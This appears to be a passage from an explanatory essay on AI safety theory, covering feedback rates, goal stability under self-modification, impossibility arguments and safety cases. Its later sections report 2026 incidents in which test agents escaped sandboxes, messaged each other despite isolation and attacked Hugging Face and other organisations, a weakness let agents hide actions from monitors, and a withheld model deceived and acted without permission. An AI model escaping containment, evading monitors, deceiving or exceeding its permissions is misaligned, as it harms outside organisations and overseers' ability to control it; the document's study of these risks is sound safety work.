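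To see why, suppose the controller knows only that x lies in an interval of width W. One step later, the width is |a| · W. A message of R bits can identify which of 2ᴿ equal parts contains x, which reduces the width to |a| · W/2ᴿ. The interval therefore shrinks only if 2ᴿ is greater than |a|. For a = 2, one bit per step keeps the width constant, and two bits halve it at every step. An average slightly above one bit per step, such as 11 bits every ten steps, is enough to shrink it over time.

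The theorem shows when control is possible as well as when it is not, because a suitable controller exists for this system at any feedback rate above the minimum. Very little feedback is needed when deviations grow slowly. If they grow by 1 per cent per step, slightly more than one bit every 70 steps is enough.

Rodrick Wallace has used the data-rate theorem to argue that cognition, including artificial intelligence, is inherently unstable. *Embodied cognition, embodied regulation, and the Data Rate Theorem* (Wallace, 2014) is an early example, and Wallace, Leonova and Gochhait later developed the approach in *Entropy*. Wallace reasons that thinking involves choosing, which reduces uncertainty, so information theory can describe any thinking system. He also holds that such systems, like blood pressure, go out of control without constant regulation. By the theorem, a regulator must therefore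 supply control information faster than the environment disturbs the system.

The theorem assumes the instability, so it can't establish it. It gives the feedback a system needs if |a| is 1 or more, but researchers would have to measure whether that is true of a particular AI system. The bank's loan program calculates each score from the form alone and carries nothing over to the next applicant, so it has no deviation that could grow. An agent that works from its own notes does carry errors forward. Researchers could put a small error into the notes and observe whether it grows or the agent corrects it. The fact that many biological processes need regulation is a reason to make such measurements, but it can't replace them.

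The quantities in the theorem also have no clear counterparts in Wallace's theory. In the equation, x is a number and the bits describe its value. A reviewer of the *Entropy* paper asked what "entropy" meant in this framework and whether it measured a channel's capacity. Unless someone defines the deviation and measures how fast it grows, there is no rate to compare with the feedback an AI system receives.

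Even if the premise is true, it implies only that AI systems need enough feedback to be stable. Some fighter aircraft are unstable by design and fly safely because computers correct them many times a second. The theorem is still a useful warning about agents that work for long periods without supervision. If a loan officer checks the work of the bank's agent once every 100 steps and can only approve or reject it, the agent gets at most 0.01 bits of feedback per step. In the simple model above, that is too little to control deviations that grow by more than 0.7 per cent per step. The officer could control faster growth by checking more often or giving more detailed corrections.

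## Keeping goals fixed through self-modification

An agent that rewrites its own code or builds a successor can lose its original goal, whereas one that only makes mistakes during a task still has it. A participant in the online discussion *Imagine a world where minds run on physics* describes how this loss might happen gradually. An AI builds a slightly worse successor, which then does something slightly stupid, and after a trillion such steps the result is a disaster. As with other tasks that have no planned end, the total risk can stay low only if the error probabilities of all the steps add up to a small number.

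### What a proof of impossibility would have to show

Yampolskiy quotes a statement by Yudkowsky of what someone would have to prove to show that stable goals are impossible. Yudkowsky posted it to a mailing list in March 2006, according to the references in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, the journal version of Yampolskiy's paper. The proof would have to establish one of two things:

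- An AI cannot move to new hardware, or modify itself where it is, and knowably keep the same decision system, meaning whatever determines what it is trying to achieve.
- Nobody can knowably tie the AI's decisions to the outcomes its programmers intended, because the AI's picture of the world keeps changing.

Suppose the bank lets its loan program rewrite itself every month, with the goal of lending to people who will repay. In the first kind of failure, the program ends up with a different goal, such as refusing as many people as possible. In the second, the goal stays the same, but the program now counts customers as having repaid if they took out a new loan to pay off the old one.

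Both conditions require a low cumulative probability of failure over many rounds of modification, not certainty. If a design had a total failure probability of one in a million, and its designers could know this, the claim of impossibility would be false. A theorem that nobody can be absolutely certain of an AI's goals would not rule out that design. Neither would Rice's theorem, because designers can make a particular program easy to check.

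Yudkowsky had no such design. In May 2006, he wrote to the same list that he had been unable to describe rigorously how an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, which chooses the action with the best average result, would modify itself.

### Löb's theorem

Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved that the action is safe. Before it builds a successor that follows the same rule, it tries to prove that the successor will take only safe actions. The obstacle to this proof is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

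Let T be a consistent system of axioms and rules that can express ordinary arithmetic, and let □φ stand for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. In words, T can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ anyway.

The derivation uses the sentence ψ, "If T proves this sentence, then φ". Arithmetic can express such sentences when formulas are coded as numbers.

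1. Assume that T proves □φ → φ.
2. If T proved ψ, it could also verify that proof, and so prove □ψ. From ψ and □ψ it could then prove φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves □ψ → □φ.
3. From steps 1 and 2, T proves □ψ → φ.
4. But □ψ → φ is what ψ means, so T has now proved ψ.
5. T can verify this proof, so T proves □ψ.
6. From steps 3 and 5, T proves φ.

Now let φ be "0 = 1". Then □φ → φ means that T does not prove 0 = 1, so T is consistent. If T could prove this, it would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. It also can't prove its own soundness, the stronger property that everything it proves is true.

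### Successors that have to use a weaker logic

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to agents that build successors. An agent "tiles" if it approves successors of its own kind, as identical tiles continue a pattern. Suppose the agent and its successor both use T:

1. By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove that if the successor takes an action b, then T proves that b is safe.
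2. To approve the successor, the agent needs to prove that if the successor takes b, then b is safe.
3. To get from the first statement to the second, it needs "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe", for every b that the successor might choose.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a particular b only if it already proves that b is safe.

The agent would therefore have to check all its successor's possible actions in advance, and an agent that could do that would have little need for a more capable successor.

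It can approve a successor that uses a weaker logic. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ with the added assumption that everything T₀ proves is true. Build T₂ from T₁ and T₃ from T₂ in the same way. An agent that starts with T₃ can have three generations of successors:

| Agent | Logic | Strongest of these logics it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| Original | T₃ | T₂ |
| First successor | T₂ | T₁ |
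| Second successor | T₁ | T₀ |
| Third successor | T₀ | None |

Each generation can prove less than the one before. For example, a program could search every proof in T₂ and halt if it finds a contradiction. The original agent can prove that this program never halts, but the first successor can't.

Designers can make this limit less severe by starting with T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, which allows a million generations. Anyone who believes that ordinary arithmetic is sound has good reason to accept all the added assumptions. But the designers must set an arbitrary number of generations in advance, and the agent can never build a successor with a better logic than its own.

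The Löbian obstacle is a theorem about agents that require a proof, in their own logic, that a successor is safe. It doesn't show that their goals would change, because an agent that strictly followed this rule would refuse to build a successor it couldn't approve. It would keep its goals and give up the improvement. The theorem also doesn't rule out meeting Yudkowsky's earlier conditions, because an agent that can't prove its successor is safe may still have strong evidence that the risk is very low.

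### Changing the task or the logic

Yudkowsky had discussed a similar difficulty with the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the change is an improvement. One remedy is to hard-code a rule that a new proof checker may accept only sentences the old one would accept. He considered this interesting but unsatisfying, because he wanted an AI that could weigh different foundations for mathematics.

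*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests that the second agent should only prove theorems and never act. If it also supplies its proofs, the first agent can check them line by line, without assuming that everything the second agent might prove is true. In a self-modifying machine, this could mean that some of the code can't be rewritten. Fixing the part that decides on actions makes the machine's goals easier to preserve but prevents that part from improving.

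Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, proposes that the first agent prove that safety proofs will exist for its successor's actions when the successor acts, rather than prove directly that those actions are safe. If the successor's code prevents it from acting without such a proof, the first agent can establish this without assuming that whatever T proves is true. The people who rely on the system still have to make that assumption. Payor claims only that this approach seems to be enough for basic tiling.

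Other researchers alter the logic. Löb's theorem needs three rules: if T proves a statement, T proves that it does so; T can itself prove this rule; and T can combine provable statements to prove what follows from them. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), the standard logics of knowledge and belief in game theory, computer science and philosophy include these rules, and they become inconsistent once agents can form self-referential sentences. Even the principle that a rational agent's beliefs don't contradict each other causes this, because it is the "0 = 1" case again. The paper presents two logics that avoid the problem and argues that they remain a defensible model of human-like knowledge and belief. An agent also needs a way to choose actions and judge successors, which a logic of belief does not provide by itself.

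A system can also trust parts of itself. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) notes that ZFC, the usual set of axioms for mathematics, can prove the consistency of any finite set of its own axioms. Any single proof uses only finitely many axioms, so such a set can be enough for a great deal of mathematics. But a successor with only this finite set couldn't prove the set consistent, so it would face the same difficulty with its own successor.

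### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent that works with probabilities doesn't have to prove that its successor is reliable. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a system can have accurate beliefs about its own probabilities, as long as those beliefs are not perfectly precise. If the system gives a sentence φ a probability strictly between a and b, the system is certain that φ's probability lies between a and b.

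To see why precision matters, let L be the sentence "the system gives L a probability below 0.5". If the system gave L a probability of 0.4, it would be certain that this probability is below 0.5 and therefore certain of L, so the probability would have to be 1. If it gave L a probability of 0.6, it would be certain that L is false, so the probability would have to be 0. The only consistent value is exactly 0.5. The system can be certain that the probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but it can't be certain whether the probability is below 0.5.

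Their theorem proves that suitable probabilities exist, but no algorithm can compute them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that can run on a computer. Each day it sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence, as if traders could buy a ticket that pays 1 if the sentence is true. The prices are set so that no trader whose strategy can be computed quickly can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. In the long run, the algorithm relies on its own later prices. Its price today for a sentence, given that tomorrow's price will be above 0.9, is about 0.9 or more.

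This is a form of self-trust that Löb's theorem doesn't prevent. However, the guarantees hold only in the limit, with no useful bound on how long the algorithm needs. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use. The guarantees concern beliefs, whereas an agent has to trust its successor's actions. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile of the researcher by the MATS training programme, Demski now models human scientific progress and AI progress as two such algorithms and asks when one should trust the other.

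*Formalizing the presumption of independence* raises the possibility of self-trust for heuristic estimators, which would revise their estimates in response to arguments that fall short of proof. Such an estimator might change its estimate after learning that a good argument exists, without seeing the argument. The paper describes this as plausible, but says nobody can investigate it properly without a clearer idea of how such an estimator would work.

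### Agents that approve their successors

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents who reason probabilistically, but he did not prove that such agents tile. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch some basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. They use versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that looked best before it made any observations. According to the summary in *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, one of their theorems states that such an agent never strictly prefers modifying itself to the best action that leaves it unchanged.

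The theorem assumes that the agent is logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every logical consequence of what it knows, including whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. A real agent builds a successor because the successor can work out things that it can't. *Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to drop this assumption, and finds that an agent may then have to explore its environment to reach the best possible result. The theorem's phrase "never strictly prefers" also allows the agent to change itself when the options are tied.

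Another difficulty was that such an agent has to model a world that contains itself. *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about Demski's research, credits Jessica Taylor, Christiano and Benja Fallenstein with a tool for this called a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. It answers at random when any fixed answer would make itself false. The post describes tiling as a severe requirement that rules out many decision theories which might otherwise seem good. In a reply under the post, a researcher reports having lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results can be strong enough and their solutions look less suspicious.

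### When a rational agent would keep its goals

An agent that can change its goals may have no reason to. Yudkowsky made this point with the example of a pill that would make him enjoy murder. He would refuse it because he doesn't want people to die. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that self-improving systems will tend to make their goals explicit unless their designers counteract this.

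Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) examined the question formally in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that the answer depends on how the agent evaluates the future. Suppose the bank's program gets one point for each good loan and expects to make 100 next year. It could rewrite its goal so that it gets 1,000 points whatever happens. It would then lend carelessly and make only 20 good loans.

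| How the agent evaluates its options | Keep the goal | Rewrite the goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By whatever goal it will have later | 100 | 1,000 | Rewrites |
| By its present goal, ignoring how its behaviour would change | 100 | 100 | Indifferent |
| By its present goal, predicting how its behaviour would change | 100 | 20 | Keeps the goal |

Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent of the third type, if it plans perfectly, modifies itself only in ways that do no harm as judged by its current goal. This result supports goal stability, but its assumptions are strong. The theorem assumes that a modification affects the world only by changing the agent's later actions, so it would not apply if a rival bank offered the program 200 good loans in return for changing its goal. The agent would also keep a badly chosen goal as firmly as a good one, so people might find it hard to correct.

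The result also depends on perfect planning, since an agent that wants to keep its goals may still misjudge the effect of a rewrite. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2021), Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak show that the result no longer holds for agents with limited rationality. Self-modification can make such an agent's performance deteriorate exponentially and gradually misalign it, even if it began with the right goals.

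### Yampolskiy's perpetual safety machine

Some writers argue that safety can't last, whatever an agent wants. In an interview on the Lex Fridman podcast, Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to divide his argument into premises, so the wording below is not his own:

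| Premise | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Perpetual motion is impossible | Consequence of physical laws |
| Controlling a superintelligence permanently is like building a perpetual safety machine | Analogy |
| AI systems will keep improving, modify themselves and meet malicious people | Forecast |
| Permanent safety requires the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a century or more | Assumption about what safety requires |
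| Nobody has kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely | Generalisation from experience |
| Verification can approach 100 per cent certainty but never reach it | True of physical systems, since every proof rests on assumptions |
| A self-modifying system can store parts of its code elsewhere | True unless something prevents it |
| A catastrophe that ends humanity allows no second chance | Reason for a strict standard |

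The analogy to perpetual motion is the weakest part of the argument. Perpetual motion would violate the laws of thermodynamics, but nobody has found a corresponding law that rules out safe AI. The premise about bugs is stricter than necessary, because a program can have many bugs without having any that could cause a catastrophe.

The premise about stored code matters because a proof about a program's code is worth little if the program can leave instructions for itself on another computer and follow them later. Designers could prevent a simple system from storing anything elsewhere, but an AI that works on the internet needs to write things there.

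None of these premises shows that the total risk must be high. Yampolskiy concludes in *On Controllability of AI* that people can hope only for "Safer AI", never for completely safe AI, and he holds that partial safety is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake. But a one in a billion chance of extinction is much better than one in ten, although neither is zero. He also quotes a "theorem" that the global control problem has no solution, because someone could take an AI with proven safety, remove the safeguards and spread copies that nobody can recall. People could do this even if the original AI kept its goals, so the theorem doesn't show that those goals would drift.

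The paper presents several contrary views. Yudkowsky thought it should be possible, "in principle and in difficult practice", for an AI to improve itself and knowably keep its preferences stable. Christiano didn't regard early failures as strong evidence of impossibility, because researchers usually either solve a clean algorithmic problem within ten years or prove it impossible. Tobias Baumann, who studies risks of severe suffering from AI, put the chance of successful alignment in a narrow sense at about 80 per cent after allowing for other people's doubts. He argued that designers are free to choose an AI's structure and goals, and that only one approach has to work. Yampolskiy replies that these are mostly personal opinions, and that nobody has proved the problem solvable. He is right, but the lack of such a proof doesn't show that the problem is impossible to solve. Yudkowsky distinguished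 between calling something "impossible" because there is a mathematical proof from stated axioms and calling it "impossible" to mean "I can't see any way to do that".

LeCun disagrees with Yampolskiy about the risk for other reasons. According to Koçak and colleagues, he expects developers to improve AI gradually, countermeasures to follow each advance, and personal AI assistants to block manipulation much as spam filters block junk mail. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people can recover from failures. Theorems about self-modification don't settle either question. LeCun's argument doesn't guarantee permanent safety either, so both could be right, because the risk might be manageable even though nobody can guarantee safety forever.

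### Ellen and Landry's argument from self-sustaining machinery

Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry argue that advanced AI would eventually kill everyone even if its designers gave it harmless goals. Their argument concerns machinery that learns and can maintain and replace all its own parts without people. It has four main premises:

1. Parts wear out, so the machinery has to keep making new ones. Its hardware and code therefore change over time.
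2. Some changes happen to affect the surroundings in ways that help the changed parts last or multiply. Those parts become more common, whether or not any goal favours them.
3. Machinery needs different conditions from living things. Making silicon chips takes temperatures above 1,400°C, for example, while human bodies survive only in a narrow range.
4. To prevent harmful effects, the AI has to detect, predict and correct them, and it can do this for only a small share of all the effects it has on the world.

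They conclude that the environment would drift towards what the machinery needs and away from what people need. Ellen distinguishes two versions of the claim. The weaker is that nobody can guarantee the risk of extinction will stay below an acceptable level. The stronger is that the probability of extinction approaches certainty over time.

Critics reply that an AI with an explicit goal would judge any change to that goal, or to how it interprets the goal, as bad by its present standard, and would therefore prevent it. An AI can also compare a 256-bit checksum of its code after each copy, so that a random change escapes notice only about once in 10⁷⁷ times and natural selection has almost no variation to act on. Ellen answers that an AI can correct only what it can detect. Learning also keeps producing new code, and selection acts on the physical effects of all the parts together, so an exact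 copy of the goal wouldn't be enough.

This answer has some force, since industries have changed the climate without anyone intending it. But incomplete control isn't enough to establish the conclusion. A chip factory can run a furnace at 1,400°C in a building where people work because its operators control the few effects that would kill the workers, while ignoring many others. Ellen regards temperature as a misleading example because countless other conditions would be harder to measure and control. He also accepts that the real question is whether more control is possible than is necessary, but he doesn't estimate either amount, and there is no estimate in Landry's argument as he outlines it.

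Ellen presents the argument informally and leaves out the formal reasoning, so it is not a theorem. Its second premise draws on natural selection, a well-established process in living things, but how strongly selection would act on machinery designed to suppress variation is an empirical question. Even the stronger version of the argument doesn't establish when extinction would happen. If the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion each year, extinction would be almost certain eventually, but it would take a billion years on average.

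## Safety claims that rest on assumptions

Regulators approve aircraft and nuclear reactors without a guarantee that nothing will go wrong. They decide how much risk to tolerate, restrict the conditions in which operators may use the system, and require its developers to show that the risk stays within the tolerated level under those conditions. Engineers call the developers' argument, with its evidence and stated assumptions, a safety case.

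*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to the most capable AI models, and uses "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk.

Someone therefore has to decide which risks are acceptable. The assessors of the British reactor's protection software had a numerical standard of one failure in 1,000 demands. AI developers often use vaguer standards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying models with certain dangerous capabilities until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". An assessor can't determine an acceptable failure rate from that phrase alone.

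### A safety case for the loan agent

Suppose the bank wants its agent to approve and pay out loans by itself. It can tolerate one excessive loan in 10,000 applications, where "excessive" means more than four times the applicant's income. It also limits the agent to salaried customers whose employers send payroll records to the bank. The top claim of the safety case is that, under these conditions, the agent makes an excessive loan on at most one application in 10,000. Three claims support it:

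| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Every payment goes through the filter | The payment system's settings, which accept instructions only from the filter | The agent has no other route to the accounts and can't create one |
| The filter refuses any loan above four times the recorded income | A machine-checked proof | The bank runs the same code that the proof covers, on a computer that works correctly |
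| At most one recorded income in 10,000 is too high | A check of all 240,000 records from last year, which found 24 such errors | This year's records are at least as accurate |

If all three claims are true, the agent can make an excessive loan only when the recorded income is too high, which happens at most once in 10,000 applications. The top claim also assumes that the bank has defined an excessive loan correctly, but the definition permits several loans to one customer, each below the limit.

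### How doubt about assumptions limits the result

Let A mean that all the assumptions hold, and let F mean that the agent makes an excessive loan on a particular application. Then

P(F) = P(F | A) · P(A) + P(F | not A) · P(not A).

If the assumptions hold, the probability of failure is at most 0.0001. If any of them is false, the safety case sets no limit, so the bank has to allow for a probability of 1. With 95 per cent confidence in the assumptions, the bound is

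0.0001 × 0.95 + 1 × 0.05 = 0.050095,

or about 5 per cent. This is 500 times what the bank can tolerate, and nearly all of it comes from doubt about the assumptions.

| Failure rate if the assumptions hold | Bound at 95% confidence | Bound at 99% confidence | Bound at 99.99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.01% | 1.01% | 0.02% |
| 1 in a million | 5.00% | 1.00% | 0.01% |

Making the payroll records 100 times more accurate would hardly change the bound at 95 per cent confidence. Doubt also adds up when a safety case rests on many assumptions. With four assumptions that each have a 1 per cent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 4 per cent.

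Failures are rare if all the assumptions hold, but may be common if even one is false. The 5 per cent bound therefore doesn't mean that one application in 20 will go wrong. Doubt about the assumptions affects every application at once, so the bank can't reduce it by handling more of them.

The bound is also pessimistic, because slightly less accurate payroll records might double the failure rate but wouldn't make every loan excessive. If the bank could show that the agent fails on at most one application in 100 even when an assumption is false, the bound would fall to about 6 in 10,000. Checking early loans also helps, because a very high failure rate would show up on the first day. The bank would then mainly have to worry about an unacceptable failure rate that is too low to notice quickly.

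### Arguing doubts down

In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby argue that no single number can express confidence in a safety case. They want its argument to be indefeasible, which roughly means that developers have looked hard enough to be confident that no new information would overturn it. Developers search for "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, then investigate each one and record the result. If they can't resolve a defeater, they have to decide consciously whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

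For example, someone at the bank might point out that the agent could find an employee's password and pay out a loan without using the filter. The bank could then remove all passwords from the agent's computer and require a physical key for manual payments. Someone else might notice that one employer has just changed its payroll software, so the bank could exclude that employer's staff until it had checked the new records. Both changes make an assumption more likely to hold without requiring the bank to invent a probability.

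This method works well for doubts that someone has thought of. Confidence that no other doubts remain is still a judgement, as is the probability that a simple backup has no faults. The calculation above shows how much depends on that judgement, even if nobody can quantify it exactly.

Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment with 27 programs with John Knight, warns in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't, which is known as confirmation bias. One of her examples is a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed from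 the aircraft's long service record that it was already safe.

Leveson recommends that analysts try to show that a system is unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn about confirmation bias, and their remedy is to search for defeaters, which are reasons the safety argument might be wrong. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, focus them on the main risks, and call them "risk cases". The disagreement is therefore mostly about who looks for the flaws. If the team seeking approval also lists the defeaters, the same bias can affect both the safety case and the list.

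### Isolation that failed in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that separates a program from other systems. Instead they reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and other organisations. METR's August report found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

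The failed assumption was that the agents were isolated from the outside world and from each other. The bank similarly assumes that its agent can reach the accounts only through the filter. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The company had wrongly assumed that the configuration confined the models to the test. Google and Meta have reported escapes from test environments as well, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a *New York Times* investigation carried by DT Next.

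The same investigation reports that, months before the July attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. A spokesperson said that OpenAI takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. If the employees' account is accurate, OpenAI had a defeater in writing and didn't resolve it. In that case, a better search for doubts would not have helped, because the executives had already heard this one and put the schedule first.

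OpenAI has since added monitoring that looks for signs of trouble in a model's internal activity, reasoning and actions. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company ran records of the July incident through the new system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because OpenAI had strengthened the system after the incident.

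Isolation failed again in a second escape on 20 September, but this time monitoring worked. A research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access during training. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

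Monitoring limits the damage only if people can act before the agent does. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a 30-minute target for issuing an alert. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity. An hour would have been soon enough to protect Hugging Face in July, but a faster agent could do harm within that time. IT之家 reports that OpenAI can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of being told to, so the slow steps are detection and human judgement.

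Monitoring adds less protection if the agents that can escape the sandbox can also evade the monitor, which is a realistic concern. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

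### Safety cases for training

Safety cases usually concern whether to put a system into use, but the incidents of 2026 happened earlier, during tests and training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model tries out actions and training strengthens those that score well. Ideally, the company writes, this documentation would amount to a safety case.

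The proposed case covers three things: training models to behave as intended, containing them, and monitoring them. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out the procedure around it:

- Another team member writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
- Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
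- If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, a plan for pausing every affected run takes effect.
- If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

The dissent report directly addresses confirmation bias, and the training team can't just ignore it. The pause plan allows for the possibility that an assumption fails after approval. But the person who writes the dissent report and the leaders with a veto all work for a company that gains from finishing the training run. OpenAI would counter this by holding senior leaders responsible for the safety case in their performance reviews and giving auditors enough access to check its contents.

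The proposal covers reinforcement learning but not the use of a model inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. Evidence about one model may therefore reveal little about the next. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubts that the plan would be enough, but considers it far better than current practice if OpenAI carries it out in full.

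### Developments since October

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without live internet access. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* reports that the limits on what an agent can reach must now hold even when the agent makes sustained, sophisticated attempts to bypass them. OpenAI tests this by having teams of its strongest models try to escape, and they found flaws the company hadn't known about. The safety case therefore has to assume that the agents in these tests are as capable, and try as hard, as any that OpenAI will train next, but it no longer has to assume that agents won't look for a way out.

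By 18 November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It had also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a *Wall Street Journal* interview that thezvi quotes, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. This is some evidence that internal review can stop a release, although OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason, since a model that exceeds its instructions annoys users.

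Outside assessors could reduce the reliance on the company's own judgement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will examine four claims about whether models covertly work against their developers:

- Training did not encourage such behaviour.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it in internal use.
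- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

The other claims depend partly on the claim about detection, because a clean record in tests and internal use would be much weaker evidence of safety if a model could hide its reasoning.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but criticises the terms. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged employee-like access. Instead, the assessors get short pilot projects and can speak only to certain people, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This last gap is serious because a safety case usually assumes that staff follow the procedures it describes.

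On 30 November, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI in general may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and that the first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

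Using perplexity for this purpose assumes that it tracks what a model can do. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories. The figures OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

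### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act doesn't require perfection either. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life. Developers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. They must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backups or fail-safe plans, and protect it against attacks, including adversarial perturbations. Under Article 9, any remaining risk must be acceptable.

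The Act gives no number for "appropriate". What counts as appropriate depends on the system's purpose, so the bank would still have to justify its tolerable failure rate and the assumptions behind it. Article 15 would cover the bank's loan program because the Act classifies assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. It would not cover a training run at OpenAI, since the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

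The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.
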